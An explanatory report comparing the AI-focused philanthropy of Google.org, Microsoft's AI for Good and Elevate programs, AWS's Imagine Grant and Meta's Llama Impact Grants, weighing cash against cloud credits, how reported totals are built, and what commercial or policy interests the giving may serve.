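# Google.org compared with Microsoft AI for Good and other tech philanthropies

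## Google.org: cash grants, cloud credits and lent engineers

Large technology companies give money, computing and staff time to nonprofits, universities and public bodies. Google does most of this through Google.org, which counts its giving from 2004. Microsoft runs a group of programs called AI for Good, and Amazon and Meta run grant schemes built around their own cloud services and AI models. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, is a newer donor. AI is now a main focus of giving for all of them, and some also pay for research on AI's risks and the rules that should apply to it.

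A corporate giving arm is either a department of a company or a foundation that the company funds and controls. Its budget normally comes from the company each year, and it can use the company's products and engineers. An independent foundation has its own endowment and board. In the United States, a private foundation, even one set up by a company, must spend roughly 5% of its assets each year and file a public tax return that lists its grants. A company that gives directly from its own budget doesn't have to do either, so outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish. Google.org describes itself as a corporate philanthropy, and its head, Maggie Johnson, is a Google vice president.

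A cash grant is usually for a named project, but if it is unrestricted, the recipient may spend it on anything within its charitable purpose. Cloud credits are prepaid use of the donor's own computing services, and the recipient cannot exchange them for money. Donated software and advertising are in-kind gifts. In pro bono engineering, the donor's paid technical staff work on a recipient's project at no charge.

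A dollar of cloud credits can cost the donor less than a dollar of cash, and be worth less to the charity. Suppose a cloud company gives a charity $100 of credits at list price, and the charity uses $80 of them before they expire. If running the servers costs the company 40 cents per dollar of list price, the gift costs it $32. If a rival would have sold the charity the same computing for 70 cents on the dollar, the gift saves the charity $56. The company still announces a $100 gift. These amounts can be closer to $100 in other cases. If servers are scarce and the company turns away a paying customer, the gift costs it close to the full price. If the charity had already budgeted for exactly this service, the credits are nearly as good as cash. The donor may also earn money later, if a charity that built its system on free credits starts paying when they run out.

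### What the $6 billion contains

In its *Impact Report 2025* (2025), Google.org reported nearly $6 billion in funding since 2004, more than $18 billion in product donations and 4.4 million hours of staff time. The giving began with a promise by Google's founders to contribute employee time and about 1% of the company's equity and profits "in some form". The promise is too vague to check against any of these totals.

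The $6 billion includes employees' personal donations as well as company money. It covers gifts from "Google.org and Googlers", and Google.org separately puts employee donations and the company's match at nearly $2.5 billion combined. A Google fact sheet about its presence in Alabama likewise defines funding as cash grants, "social impact funding", employee donations and gift match. The $2.5 billion appears to be part of the $6 billion. If so, about $3.5 billion remains for everything else, an average of $175 million a year over twenty years. Google paid the matching part of the $2.5 billion, but employees chose where that money went, and Google.org doesn't report how much was match and how much was donations.

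The $18 billion in products is a much less reliable figure. It includes free search advertising, office software and, more recently, the AI products Gemini and NotebookLM. Google.org says its data come from internal records and the organizations it supports, but it does not say how it prices donated products. If it uses list prices, the invented example applies even more strongly, because one more software account costs Google very little.

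On its summary page, Google.org reports 4.4 million "pro-bono hours," but 3.8 million of them are employee volunteering of every kind. Full-time technical work through the Google.org Fellowship accounts for a little over 500,000, or about 11% of the total.

Google.org reports giving more than $265 million and 200,000 pro bono hours for using AI on social problems. The money is under 5% of the funding total. The true share for AI is higher, because some of the more than $900 million Google.org has given to academic research also went to AI and computing, but outsiders can't work out how much higher.

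These figures end on December 31, 2024. The report was Google.org's first, and no later edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The web version, *2025 Google.org Impact Report* (2025), has the same totals. Later giving has to be added up from individual announcements, in which promises and payments are easy to confuse. In October 2026, for example, Georgia Tech (2026) announced that it "receives $5 million" from Google.org to help scientists use AI, but it had received $2.25 million for the first year, and the rest was a commitment.

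### An award from application to prototype

Google.org's AI for Government Innovation challenge combines cash, credits and staff time. Google (2026) opened it on February 18 with $30 million. According to its applicant guide, *Google.org Impact Challenge*, nonprofits, universities and for-profit social enterprises could apply until April 3, but individuals could not. Google.org also excluded research proposals and projects that would only improve a government's internal office work. The money goes to the organization that applies, while public agencies take part as partners and users. Applicants could start without a partner, but finalists had to provide a letter of support or similar proof from a government body.

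Google.org asked applicants to build each project around generative AI, or around agentic AI that carries out tasks in several steps. They also had to align their work with Google's AI Principles and show that other governments could copy the result.

Each winner gets from $1 million to $3 million or more for the named project and has up to 36 months to spend it. The lead applicant receives the whole sum and can pass part of it to partners. Recipients must, as far as possible, release any software or other intellectual property from the project free of charge under a permissive open-source license. This benefits the public and makes it easier for a government to take the code to another supplier later.

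Winners also join an accelerator, which takes a fixed cohort through a program lasting several months. Google gives each team training, mentoring, a program manager and an "AI coach", an engineer who advises on technical strategy and implementation. The guide scheduled a kickoff for September 2026 and a demonstration day for December, when teams were to show prototypes to government officials and civic technology leaders. Teams commit about four hours a week outside the two in-person events. The recipient's own staff still do the building, so the support is closer to consulting than to lending out a development team.

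Recipients can also get up to $200,000 each in cloud credits if they pass an eligibility review and accept Google Cloud's terms of service. Applicants did not have to use Google products to win, but the guide listed three for them to consider, including Gemini Enterprise, a platform for AI agents.

On the page *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*, Google.org names 15 recipients, so the average is about $2 million if the whole $30 million goes out. It does not list individual amounts. Even if all 15 took the maximum in credits, that would add only $3 million at list price, and this award is therefore mostly cash. The projects are quite practical:

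- Code for America Labs is working with the US tax agency to speed up free tax filing for low-income households.
- Froncort.AI, with India's national tuberculosis program, aims to guide health workers to clusters of infection.
- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology is combining live transit data for Washington's public transport authority.
- TOJIL is helping prosecutors in Oaxaca, Mexico, draft case documents and clear backlogs.

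The AI for Science challenge, which Google (2026) launched on the same day, follows the same model for researchers. It also began at $30 million, but by October 14 *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* (Johnson, 2026) put the sum at $36 million. Nine of the 17 projects are in health and eight in climate and environmental science, according to the recipients' page, also called *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*. *Google funds UCT to accelerate AI platform* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the University of Cape Town's award is $1.6 million, for mapping genetic variants that affect how African patients process medicines. An earlier AI for Science fund shared $20 million among 12 organizations, according to Google's *We’re announcing the 12 recipients of our AI for Science fund*.

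Before these came two cohorts of the Generative AI Accelerator, for nonprofits building tools on models that produce text, images or code.

| Round | Announced funding | Recipients | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI Accelerator, 2024 | over $20 million | 21 | about $1.0 million |
| Generative AI Accelerator, 2025 | $30 million | 20 | $1.5 million |
| AI for Science fund | $20 million | 12 | $1.7 million |
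| AI for Government Innovation, 2026 | $30 million | 15 | $2.0 million |
| AI for Science challenge, 2026 | $36 million | 17 | $2.1 million |

Google.org appears to have moved toward larger awards, judging by simple averages. Its first 46 Impact Challenges provided $310 million to more than 550 organizations, or roughly $560,000 each.

The two Generative AI cohorts total 41 organizations and about $50 million in awards. The *Impact Report 2025* gives the same figures for what Google.org had "provided", although its funding totals are supposed to end with 2024. "Provided" therefore seems to include awards that Google.org had announced but not yet paid. The nonprofits themselves project that they will reach 45 million people by 2028.

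### The Fellowship and CiviForm

The Google.org Fellowship requires a greater commitment from staff than the accelerator. Teams of Google employees leave their normal jobs to work full time for a nonprofit or public body for up to six months. The program grew out of a pilot in which five employees helped Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, build tools to find patterns in data so that police could identify victims faster. Google then expected fellows to give 50,000 hours in 2019. By the end of 2024, the total had passed 500,000 hours, which Google.org equates to 240 working years. That averages about 40 people working full time over six years.

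Google.org's help to a single recipient can be substantial. It gave Wadhwani AI, an Indian nonprofit, $2 million and lent it nine fellows for six months to develop CottonAce, an app that identifies cotton pests from photographs and advises farmers when to spray. If we assume an engineer costs Google $300,000 a year, the fellows' time was worth about $1.35 million.

CiviForm is the Fellowship's best-known public project. Fellows helped the City of Seattle build it as an online portal where residents can apply for several benefits, such as childcare and food programs, without starting over each time. The firm Exygy maintains the open-source code. Bloomington in Indiana, Charlotte in North Carolina and the State of Arkansas have since adopted the portal.

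Google.org claims in the *Impact Report 2025* that CiviForm cuts residents' application time by 90%. It does not say how long applications took before and after, which benefits it compared or who measured the time. Google.org generally combines internal data with reports from the organizations it supports, so the figure comes from the parties who built or run the portal. It quotes an Arkansas official who praises the data on how residents use state programs but does not mention time saved. A large saving is plausible when one form replaces several paper ones, but the 90% figure is best read as a claim by the donor. The same applies to CottonAce's reported 20% rise in farmers' profits, and to the finding that organizations with fellows reached their goals in less than half the usual time, for which Google.org describes no comparison group.

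It is unclear whether the Fellowship still runs in this form. In August 2026, *Google.org's Global Programs*, a page on its website, still described teams working full time for up to six months. But an undated announcement from Tech To The Rescue, a nonprofit that matches charities with volunteer technology firms, mentions a Google.org "Skills-Based Volunteering Fellowship". Fifteen organizations, some found through that scheme, get engineers from Tech To The Rescue's network of more than 2,000 companies. The 2026 challenges offer coaches and six months of "dedicated" support, with no mention of anyone leaving their job to provide it. Google.org may well be shifting from full-time secondments to lighter advice, but it has not published the number of full-time fellows in 2026, which would settle the question.

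### Policy research, and little sign of safety research

Google.org funds AI governance research (work on the laws, institutions and policies that should apply to AI) mainly through the Digital Futures Fund, which started in 2023 and pays think tanks and universities. In *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*, Johnson (2026) announced another $15 million on April 14, 2026, bringing the total commitment to over $35 million.

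The new funding has three themes. The first is work and the economy, including AI's effect on labor markets. The second is innovation and infrastructure, which covers the energy and facilities needed for "AI leadership" and national competitiveness. The third is security and governance, under which grantees will develop frameworks for responsible innovation and study how AI can make important institutions more secure. Johnson named four members of the new cohort: American Compass, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Urban Institute and CENIA, Chile's national AI center. She did not give grant amounts.

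Nothing in that description is technical AI safety research, meaning work on keeping AI systems reliable, controllable and free of severe harm. The security theme comes closest, but studying how AI can protect a bank or a hospital is different from studying whether the AI itself is safe. Google.org has not published the projects, so some grants could still include technical safety work.

Two other programs support work close to AI safety research. According to Google, its Academic Research Awards supported 56 projects in 2025 and had a category for AI in privacy and safety. The category's wording suggests using AI to protect people, though some projects may also study the safety of models. In the AI for Science challenge, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, will extract understandable concepts from medical AI models to find signs of disease. Safety researchers use similar methods,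 but to study how AI systems work internally. Outside these programs, Google has also contributed to joint funds for AI safety research with other developers.

Google.org's $120 million AI Opportunity Fund, which pays for AI education and training around the world, is more than three times the size of the Digital Futures Fund.

### What Google stands to gain

Google sells cloud computing and AI models, and several of these programs introduce likely customers to those products. Accelerator teams get training and credits for Google's AI tools. The $75 million US part of the AI Opportunity Fund offers people such as veterans free access to Google's AI Essentials course. Google also benefits as an employer. When it introduced the Fellowship, it said that employees came back with sharper skills.

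Google's commercial interest is clearest in the government challenge. In its announcement, Google cited data that 80% of public servants feel empowered by AI but only 18% think their governments use it effectively, and presented the grants as a way to close that gap. Google sells AI to governments, so it profits if the gap closes. The open-source rule and the freedom to use other products limit Google's share of that profit, but it would still benefit from a general rise in government demand for AI.

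Policy research raises a different concern because Google has its own positions on the questions it pays others to study. In June 2026, according to its *Latest news* listing, the company published a white paper on its "pragmatic approach to AI governance in America". It also places Policy Fellows in think tanks, under a program separate from Google.org. Google's *Summer 2026 U.S. Host Organizations* list includes the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, where fellows work on AI policy or children's online safety. The fund's infrastructure theme covers the power supply and facilities that Google needs for its data centers.

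The best-known study of whether companies give to charity for political reasons is *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues, 2020). It compares grants by foundations linked to large US corporations with the same companies' donations through political action committees, which fund election campaigns. When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, its foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. When a member left Congress, giving to the district fell for a time. Charities with personal ties to politicians showed a similar pattern. Campaign donations, which are openly political, moved in the same way. The paper argues that generosity alone is a poor explanation for charitable giving that follows political power as closely as campaign donations do.

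From these patterns they estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is about 2.5 times what companies' political action committees give in a year, and 35% of spending on federal lobbying.

The estimate is an average across many firms, so it cannot show that 6.3% of Google.org's budget, or any particular grant, has a political motive. It also covers only cash grants and ties to members of Congress, which leaves out cloud credits, lent engineers, the funding of policy research, and any influence on regulators or foreign governments. For a company like Google, the real share could be lower or much higher. Still, the study justifies asking where the money goes and who has power there. Google publishes some of the relevant data. Its Alabama fact sheet, for example, lists $28 million in local giving by the company and its employees alongside more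 than $2 billion of investment in the state.

Google justifies the Digital Futures Fund by arguing that the benefits of AI depend on responsible development, and that independent researchers can bring industry, universities, governments and civil society into the same discussion. Johnson describes the grantees as exploring "innovation-friendly guardrails", which is a policy position as well as a research topic. The choice of grantees gives the argument some support, since they include American Compass, a conservative group that often criticizes big business, and the Urban Institute, which has little in common with it politically. But a company can also buy goodwill across the political spectrum. The grant terms would be better evidence of independence than the choice of grantees, but Johnson's announcement did not set out who controls the research questions or whether grantees may publish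 findings that Google dislikes.

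## Microsoft: AI for Earth, the AI for Good Lab and Elevate

Google.org mostly gives money, but Microsoft began its AI philanthropy by giving computing time. Its first program, AI for Earth, offered environmental researchers free use of Azure, the company's cloud service. Microsoft also has an in-house research group, the AI for Good Lab, which works on projects with outside partners and invites applications for grants. Microsoft Elevate, a much larger program started in 2025, gives money and technology to schools, colleges and nonprofits, and also sells to them.

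### AI for Earth

In July 2017, according to Microsoft's *Announcing AI for Earth*, the company committed $2 million for the next fiscal year to pay for cloud access, training and a few demonstration projects, one of which used smart mosquito traps to monitor wildlife. The first grants followed in October. Joppa's *AI for Earth and Our Oceans* reports that they gave 20 applicants in 10 countries a total of $235,000 in Azure computing, or about $12,000 each.

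That December, still in the program's first year, Microsoft raised the commitment to $50 million over five years. It planned to make more small grants, then put larger sums into the most promising projects and help them sell their services. It also said openly that it would look for ways to build the resulting advances into software platforms, including its own.

By April 2019 AI for Earth had supported 230 projects in more than 60 countries, according to Microsoft (2019). Recipients got Azure computing, data labeling or both, along with training. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy, for example, used its award to explore how to automatically identify animals in 90,000 camera-trap photographs. AI for Good was a five-year, $115 million commitment made up of AI for Earth, AI for Accessibility and AI for Humanitarian Action.

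Some later awards were larger. Microsoft's *11 changemakers chosen as recipients* (2018) announced grants of $45,000 to $200,000 each, made jointly with the National Geographic Society. A 2021 call from the Group on Earth Observations (GEO) offered up to $60,000 in funding and $60,000 in Azure credits, plus technical support from AI for Earth. Projects had to use the Planetary Computer, a collection of open environmental data and analysis tools that Microsoft had added to the program.

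In a later sustainability report, Microsoft counted more than 850 grants in 110 countries. At the first round's average grant size, 850 grants would total only about $10 million. If Microsoft spent the full $50 million, most of it must have gone to larger awards, training and the Planetary Computer.

The five years ended in December 2022. Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced an end to the program or reported how much of the $50 million it gave. The newest post under its *AI for Earth* news tag is from September 2019, although the program was still supporting projects two years later.

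The Planetary Computer has lasted longer. *La tecnología geoespacial y la IA analizan los edificios afectados* (González, 2026) describes maps of earthquake damage in Venezuela as joint work by the Planetary Computer and AI for Good. Microsoft also has an Azure product called Planetary Computer Pro, which it was promoting in November 2026 in *Join us in using AI Workflow Preview Feature*. At least some of the program's work seems to have become platform services, which was the idea in 2017.

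### The AI for Good Lab and its damage maps

The AI for Good Lab has operated since 2018. Its Microsoft researchers and data scientists work with outside partners on projects and publish their models, data and tools. One of its best-documented projects maps damaged buildings after disasters.

Aid organizations need such a map within hours, but a model trained on past disasters usually does worse on a new one, because the damage and the images are different. The Lab therefore trains a small new model each time. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, describe the steps:

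1. An analyst marks some intact and some damaged buildings on a satellite image taken after the disaster.
2. The model learns from these marks and classifies every pixel in the rest of the image.
3. The software lays existing building outlines over the result and calculates what fraction of each building's pixels look damaged.

One round takes an hour or two. In a faster version, the analyst clicks on a few buildings and the software rescores the others in seconds, but this version can't detect damage outside the known building outlines. Fortune (2025) reported that after an earthquake hit Myanmar in March 2025, Lab staff were waiting at about 11 p.m. on a Friday for a cloud-free image of Mandalay so that they could build a model for that city alone.

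The Lab has responded to 31 disasters in this way since early 2023. After the earthquakes on Venezuela's coast in June 2026, it examined about 72,000 buildings and flagged 8,400 as damaged, or 12% of those not hidden by cloud. Catholic Relief Services and its local partner, Caritas Venezuela, used the analysis to decide where to send help first, according to Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026), which summarizes a Microsoft report. The United Nations' humanitarian office passed the analysis on to other organizations.

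The latest reported use was after an earthquake in Colombia in August 2026. Microsoft says its maps informed decisions within an hour of the earthquake. That would be unusually fast, since Robinson and colleagues say results normally arrive hours to days after images become available.

Neither case comes with an estimate of lives saved. The Lab also wasn't the only source of such help in Venezuela. Euronews' *How NASA, Microsoft and the EU use AI to aid Venezuela* (2026) covered three separate efforts, so it is hard to know what responders would have lacked without Microsoft's map.

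The Lab compared its map of buildings damaged by a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, with observations on the ground. Of the buildings the map flagged, 86% really were damaged (precision), and it flagged 80% of all damaged buildings (recall). The American Red Cross was closely involved, and the paper on that response, *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023), has three Red Cross staff among its ten authors.

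The Lab estimated that its map of building damage in Black River, Jamaica, after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 had 82% precision and 96% recall. But clouds hid 65,000 of the area's 110,000 buildings. For the rest, the Lab compared the map with an expert's reading of the images, and the expert can miss the same damage that the map does.

An outside study by Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025) found a much weaker result when it compared the Lab's damage map of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey with the actual condition of health facilities. The map flagged only 43% of the damaged facilities, though it correctly left 94% of the undamaged ones unflagged. Combining the predictions over a wider area raised the share of damaged facilities flagged to 71%. Robinson and colleagues attribute the misses partly to the method, which doesn't count rubble that falls outside a building's outline. Later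 maps may be more accurate, but their paper reports no outside check of one. A map like this is much more useful for choosing which neighborhood to visit first than for determining whether a particular hospital is standing.

Unlike Google.org Fellows, who join the recipient full time, the Lab's scientists stay at Microsoft and give the partner a map or a model. The same team can apply what it learned from one disaster to the next, which a fellow on a single assignment can't do. But the partner learns less about building such tools and depends on the Lab having time to help.

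HASTE, the Lab's current mapping platform, is meant to reduce that dependence. Its code is open source, and analysts can use it without programming. They still need cloud storage and, for the slower method, graphics processors, both of which Microsoft rents out. Microsoft does not appear to publish the Lab's hours or budget, so outsiders can't compare its engineering work with the Fellowship's 500,000 hours.

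### How much of the Lab's awards is cash

The Lab also invites outside groups to apply for support. For Microsoft's 50th anniversary in 2025, it chose 20 projects in or for Washington State. Microsoft's *Investing in Washington state changemakers* (2025) described the awards as a $5 million investment over two years. Microsoft's *AI for Good Open Call* specifies that the $5 million is in Azure credits, and Microsoft announced no cash. Awardees also get to work with Lab scientists.

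The average award is $250,000 in credits, presumably valued at list price. Applicants had to show that they could run their projects on Azure. Credits may be nearly as useful as money for a computing-heavy project such as the University of Washington's work on protein design. Evergreen Goodwill, which wants to use AI to catalog donated goods, will also need people to handle those goods, and credits can't cover their wages.

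The Lab's language programs do include cash. Microsoft's *LINGUA* call, which opened in September 2025, offered up to $50,000 per project to collect speech and text in European languages with little material online, plus Azure credits for up to two years. Microsoft named the recipients in early 2026, according to Slator's *Microsoft’s AI for Good Lab Announces LINGUA Awardees*.

LINGUA Africa followed in 2026 as a joint program of the Lab, Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which supports AI for African languages. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* suggested maximum amounts for three kinds of project, though the partners could make exceptions.

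| Call | Cash per project | Credits per project | Cash share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington State, 2025 | none announced | $250,000 on average | 0% |
| LINGUA (Europe), 2025 | up to $50,000 | amount not stated | unknown |
| LINGUA Africa, data | up to $50,000 | up to $50,000 | 50% |
| LINGUA Africa, models and tools | up to $100,000 | up to $100,000 | 50% |
| LINGUA Africa, applications | up to $250,000 | up to $400,000 | 38% |

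Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reported in August that the partners had picked 26 projects from more than 800 applications. The updated *LINGUA Africa Open Call* page lists all 26, which cover more than 50 languages. Arusha Technical College is building an open dataset for Tanzanian Sign Language, and the Women Lawyers Association of Malawi is working in Chichewa on access to justice for women and girls. Recipients must release language resources under open licenses, so other developers, including Microsoft and Google, can use them.

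The cash share may be lower than the table suggests. The Masakhane African Languages Hub says some projects get cash and computing while others get only computing, and the partners haven't published individual amounts. Even if all 26 projects had received the highest suggested sum, the cash would come to $6.5 million.

It is also unclear how much of LINGUA Africa's cash comes from Microsoft. The call offers Azure and Google Cloud credits, which presumably come from the two companies, and technical help from the Lab, but it does not identify the source of the cash. The Hub has other donors. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative* (2026) named Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian development funders FCDO and IDRC as backers of an earlier call, but not Microsoft.

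### Microsoft Elevate

Elevate is far larger than anything the Lab has announced. In July 2025 Microsoft pledged more than $4 billion over five years "in cash and AI and cloud technology" to schools, community and technical colleges, and nonprofits. Some press reports wrongly called the whole sum cash. Microsoft didn't specify in the announcement how much is cash or how it will price the technology.

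The pledge averages $800 million a year. If a quarter of that were cash, Microsoft would be giving $200 million in cash, slightly more than Google.org's long-run annual average of about $175 million, excluding employee giving and the company's match. If only 5% were cash, it would be giving $40 million.

Elevate replaces Microsoft Philanthropies and Tech for Social Impact, a team that supported nonprofits. It combines "technology support, donations, and sales" for schools, community colleges and nonprofits in one organization. It also aims to help 20 million people earn a credential in AI skills within two years and to promote public policies that expand AI education.

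Microsoft presents this as a way to make sure people benefit from AI instead of losing out to it. It argues that new technology helps people only if they can get it and know how to use it. The company calls the arrangement a "non-commercial business model", in which it reinvests a share of its profits in nonprofit programs. A single organization may well be convenient for a school that needs free training, discounted software and technical support.

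A less generous reading is that Elevate helps people adjust to changes from AI that Microsoft is speeding up, at about 1% of what the company spends on cloud and AI infrastructure. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported the pledge alongside the roughly 15,000 jobs Microsoft had cut since mid-May and the record $80 billion it had spent on that infrastructure in the last fiscal year. It noted that Microsoft had not linked the cuts to AI, but described the company as both a leader in AI and a firm dealing with the disruption AI causes.

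Combining donations and sales creates a more specific problem, because the organization that decides which free products a school gets also has an interest in what the school buys later. Microsoft hasn't said what share of profits it will reinvest, so nobody can check whether it keeps its promise. It also hasn't said whether reinvested profits count toward the $4 billion. If they do, part of that money will come from the schools and nonprofits that bought its products.

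As of December 2026, 17 months after Elevate launched, there is no public figure for how much it has delivered. Microsoft's Impact Summary repeats the $4 billion pledge without breaking it down or reporting how much has gone out. The summary also lists $263 million for 37,000 nonprofits in one year, but that money is separate from Elevate and came from employee donations and the company's match. It is about twice Google's yearly average for the same kind of giving.

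### The AI Economy Institute and AI safety

Microsoft's main AI governance research effort within these programs is the AI Economy Institute, which it started inside the AI for Good Lab in January 2025. The institute, which Microsoft calls a corporate think tank, sponsors university researchers and brings them together to study how AI is changing work, education and productivity. Early projects examined policy gaps in African higher education and what AI skills and short credentials are worth in the job market.

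The institute's findings are meant to "inform Microsoft's strategy and public policy engagement" and to shape Elevate's training programs. Academics do much of the work, but the institute is part of Microsoft, unlike the think tanks and universities that Google's Digital Futures Fund supports. One of its studies is about credentials, and Elevate plans to help 20 million people earn one. If the study found that credentials barely affect wages, Microsoft would have good reason to want to know, but just as much reason not to publicize the result. The institute does promise fast publication and says its research reaches the public as well as internal teams, which is some protection against findings being withheld.

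In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) and two teachers' unions announced a "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard" for schools. One of the unions, the American Federation of Teachers, is also a partner in Elevate's training for teachers. "Safety" here refers to protecting students, families and educators, not to AI safety research.

The Lab doesn't appear to fund that kind of research. The Washington State call covered sustainability, public health and human rights, and the two LINGUA calls cover languages. Slator lists the Lab's fields as sustainability, fundamental rights, the AI economy and underserved languages. Some LINGUA Africa money can go to benchmarks, which may show where a model fails in Hausa or Luganda, but the aim is to make AI work in more languages. Microsoft supports AI safety research through joint funds with other developers, not through the Lab or Elevate.

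## Amazon and Meta: grants tied to their own cloud and models

The founders of Amazon and Meta also give away large sums of their own money. Jeff Bezos pays for the Bezos Earth Fund, which works on climate and nature. Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pay for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which supports biomedical research. This comparison excludes their giving because it doesn't come from the companies' budgets. Including it would make Amazon look far more generous than it is. Bezos pledged $10 billion to the Earth Fund, while Amazon's best-known technology grant for nonprofits has awarded about $21 million since 2018.

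### The AWS Imagine Grant

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, awards that grant through an annual competition. In the United States, any organization registered under section 501(c) of the tax code can apply, including charities and credit unions of any size or cause, except schools and universities. AWS also accepts nonprofits from a few other English-speaking countries.

There are three types of award. For the 2026 US competition, AWS set these maximum amounts:

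| Award | Type of project | Cash | Credits | Cash share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pathfinder | built around generative or agentic AI | $200,000 | $100,000 | 67% |
| Go Further, Faster | uses advanced cloud services, such as AI | $150,000 | $100,000 | 60% |
| Momentum to Modernize | basic work, such as moving servers to the cloud | $50,000 | $20,000 | 71% |

All the cash is unrestricted, which is unusual for an award based on a proposal for one project. Winners can use it for salaries or to hire a technology firm, as many do. Even when credits are counted at list price, cash makes up most of each package. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, by contrast, gave its Washington State awards entirely in credits.

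AWS staff also help with the projects. Pathfinder winners get "implementation support" from the company's Generative AI Innovation Center, while other winners get "guidance" from technical specialists. Implementation support sounds more hands-on, but AWS doesn't say how many hours either involves.

The 2025 competition had 39 winners in six countries, according to AWS's *AI for impact*. Six won Pathfinder awards, 25 won Go Further, Faster awards, and eight won Momentum to Modernize awards. The Jane Goodall Institute is turning 65 years of handwritten notes, videos and photos of wild chimpanzees into a research database. The Free Law Project is building a tool to guide people without lawyers through court forms.

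By then AWS had awarded more than $21 million to more than 180 nonprofits, an average of about $117,000 each. The total combines cash, credits and technical help, which AWS doesn't report separately. If cash made up 60% of the total, it came to about $70,000 per nonprofit. The $117,000 average is less than half the current maximum for Go Further, Faster, the most common award in 2025, so AWS either gives many winners less than the maximum or used to make smaller awards. The program averaged about $2.6 million a year over eight annual rounds. Google.org committed more than ten times that annual average to its AI for Government Innovation challenge alone.

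AWS planned to announce the 2026 winners on December 1, but no list seems to have appeared by December 5. Orbis International (2026), an eye care nonprofit, announced in October that it had been selected as a winner of a separate, invitation-only award for children's health.

### How a grant can create a customer

Applicants don't have to use AWS, but the judges consider how well a proposal describes the AWS services it would use and how well those services suit the project. An applicant planning to use Google Cloud would therefore be at a disadvantage and would have little use for the credits. AWS also suggests that applicants with questions contact their "AWS account manager", which is what a company would normally tell its customers.

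Unrestricted cash doesn't solve this problem, because the dependence comes from what the nonprofit builds. Suppose a charity wins the largest Momentum to Modernize award and moves its client database to AWS. The database costs $20,000 a year to run, so the credits last one year, and then the charity pays. A rival offers the same service for $15,000 a year, but moving would take $30,000 of engineers' time. The charity would need six years to recover that cost, so it probably stays.

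AWS could eventually profit from this award. If computing costs it 40 cents per dollar of list price, as in the earlier example, the award costs it $50,000 in cash plus $8,000 for the credits, or $58,000 in total. It then makes $12,000 a year on the charity's bill and recovers that cost in about five years. This assumes that the charity would not have become a customer anyway. Nonprofits can also apply to a separate AWS program for up to $5,000 a year in credits. If the charity got the maximum every year, AWS would need more than eight years to recover its costs, but the rival would no longer be cheaper.

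Nonprofits can move ordinary servers and standard databases to another cloud more easily than they can replace services that only Amazon sells. The American Red Cross, a 2025 winner, is building its crisis-response assistant on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running AI agents. New Zealand's foundation for the blind is using two AWS services to improve a reading companion that works through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. To leave Amazon completely, the foundation would have to replace the assistant its clients talk to as well as the cloud system behind it.

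AWS gives a different reason for the design. It wants nonprofits to treat technology as a "mission-critical component" of their projects, and notes that many need money for basic work such as moving servers. Because the package includes AWS-specific resources, AWS says the grant best suits organizations that plan to use its cloud. There is a reasonable case for this, since AWS engineers can help much more with a system they know, and a charity may be better off paying AWS for years than relying on an old server in its office. AWS also judges whether each applicant has a viable plan to sustain the project, which should make applicants think about later bills before they accept the credits.

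This explains why AWS offers credits and specialists, but not why it favors proposals that use its services. It could give the cash to the best projects on any cloud and offer the rest of the package to winners who want it.

### The Llama Impact Grants

Meta has no large cloud business to promote, so it tied its grants to Llama, its family of AI models. Anyone who accepted Meta's license could download Llama's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model on their own computers.

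The first round opened in October 2023 and drew more than 800 applications from over 90 countries, according to Meta's *Call for Applications* (2024). Meta's *Announcing the inaugural Llama Impact Grant and Llama Impact Innovation Award recipients* (2024) lists four grant recipients, which shared $1.8 million. Wadhwani AI, which Google.org also supported, received $500,000 for a reading assessment in Indian public schools. Digital Green, which advises small farmers, and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute each received $500,000 as well, and Jacaranda Health, which supports new mothers in Africa, received $300,000. Another 11 projects won Innovation Awards of up to $35,000 in cash, matched with advertising credits.

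The second round was for projects using Llama 3.1, a newer version. Meta's *Fostering Innovation and Economic Opportunity* (2025) reported that the company had budgeted up to $2 million and gave just over $1.5 million to ten recipients, an average of about $150,000. The first four grants had gone to nonprofits, but most of the second-round grants went to companies. Only Nova Escola, a Brazilian education group, was described as a nonprofit, and two other recipients were universities. Counterfake, a Turkish company, received a grant to develop its service for catching counterfeit goods online. Since Meta also assessed business plans and market demand, this round looks more like startup support than charity.

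Meta's conditions were stricter than Amazon's. Its *Llama 3.1 Impact Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2024) required Llama to be "a fundamental component" of each project. Meta preferred applicants who demonstrated the model's newest features or made it easier for other developers to use. Recipients got the money in one payment and had to spend it on the proposed project within a year and report on the results. The terms didn't include cloud credits, so recipients without other support had to pay for computing out of the grant.

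Recipients own what they build but must give Meta a permanent, free license to use, copy and publish it. Unlike the open-source rule in Google.org's government challenge, Meta's terms give these rights only to Meta.

Most of the technical help came before the awards. During the second round, Meta held nearly 60 events, including workshops and hackathons, and its mentors advised developers on using Llama. Groups that attended regional events could compete for separate grants of up to $100,000. The events helped many people who never received a grant and taught them to build with Meta's model.

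In 2025 Meta added an accelerator for startups in Nigeria, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. Meta's *Accelerating Open-Source Innovation Across Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) describes six weeks of training and mentoring, followed by a demo day for prototypes built on Llama. VC4A's *Llama Impact Accelerator*, a listing on a site for African startups, describes a prize of up to $25,000, for which Meta takes no shares. Winners could then pitch for up to $100,000 more at a regional summit.

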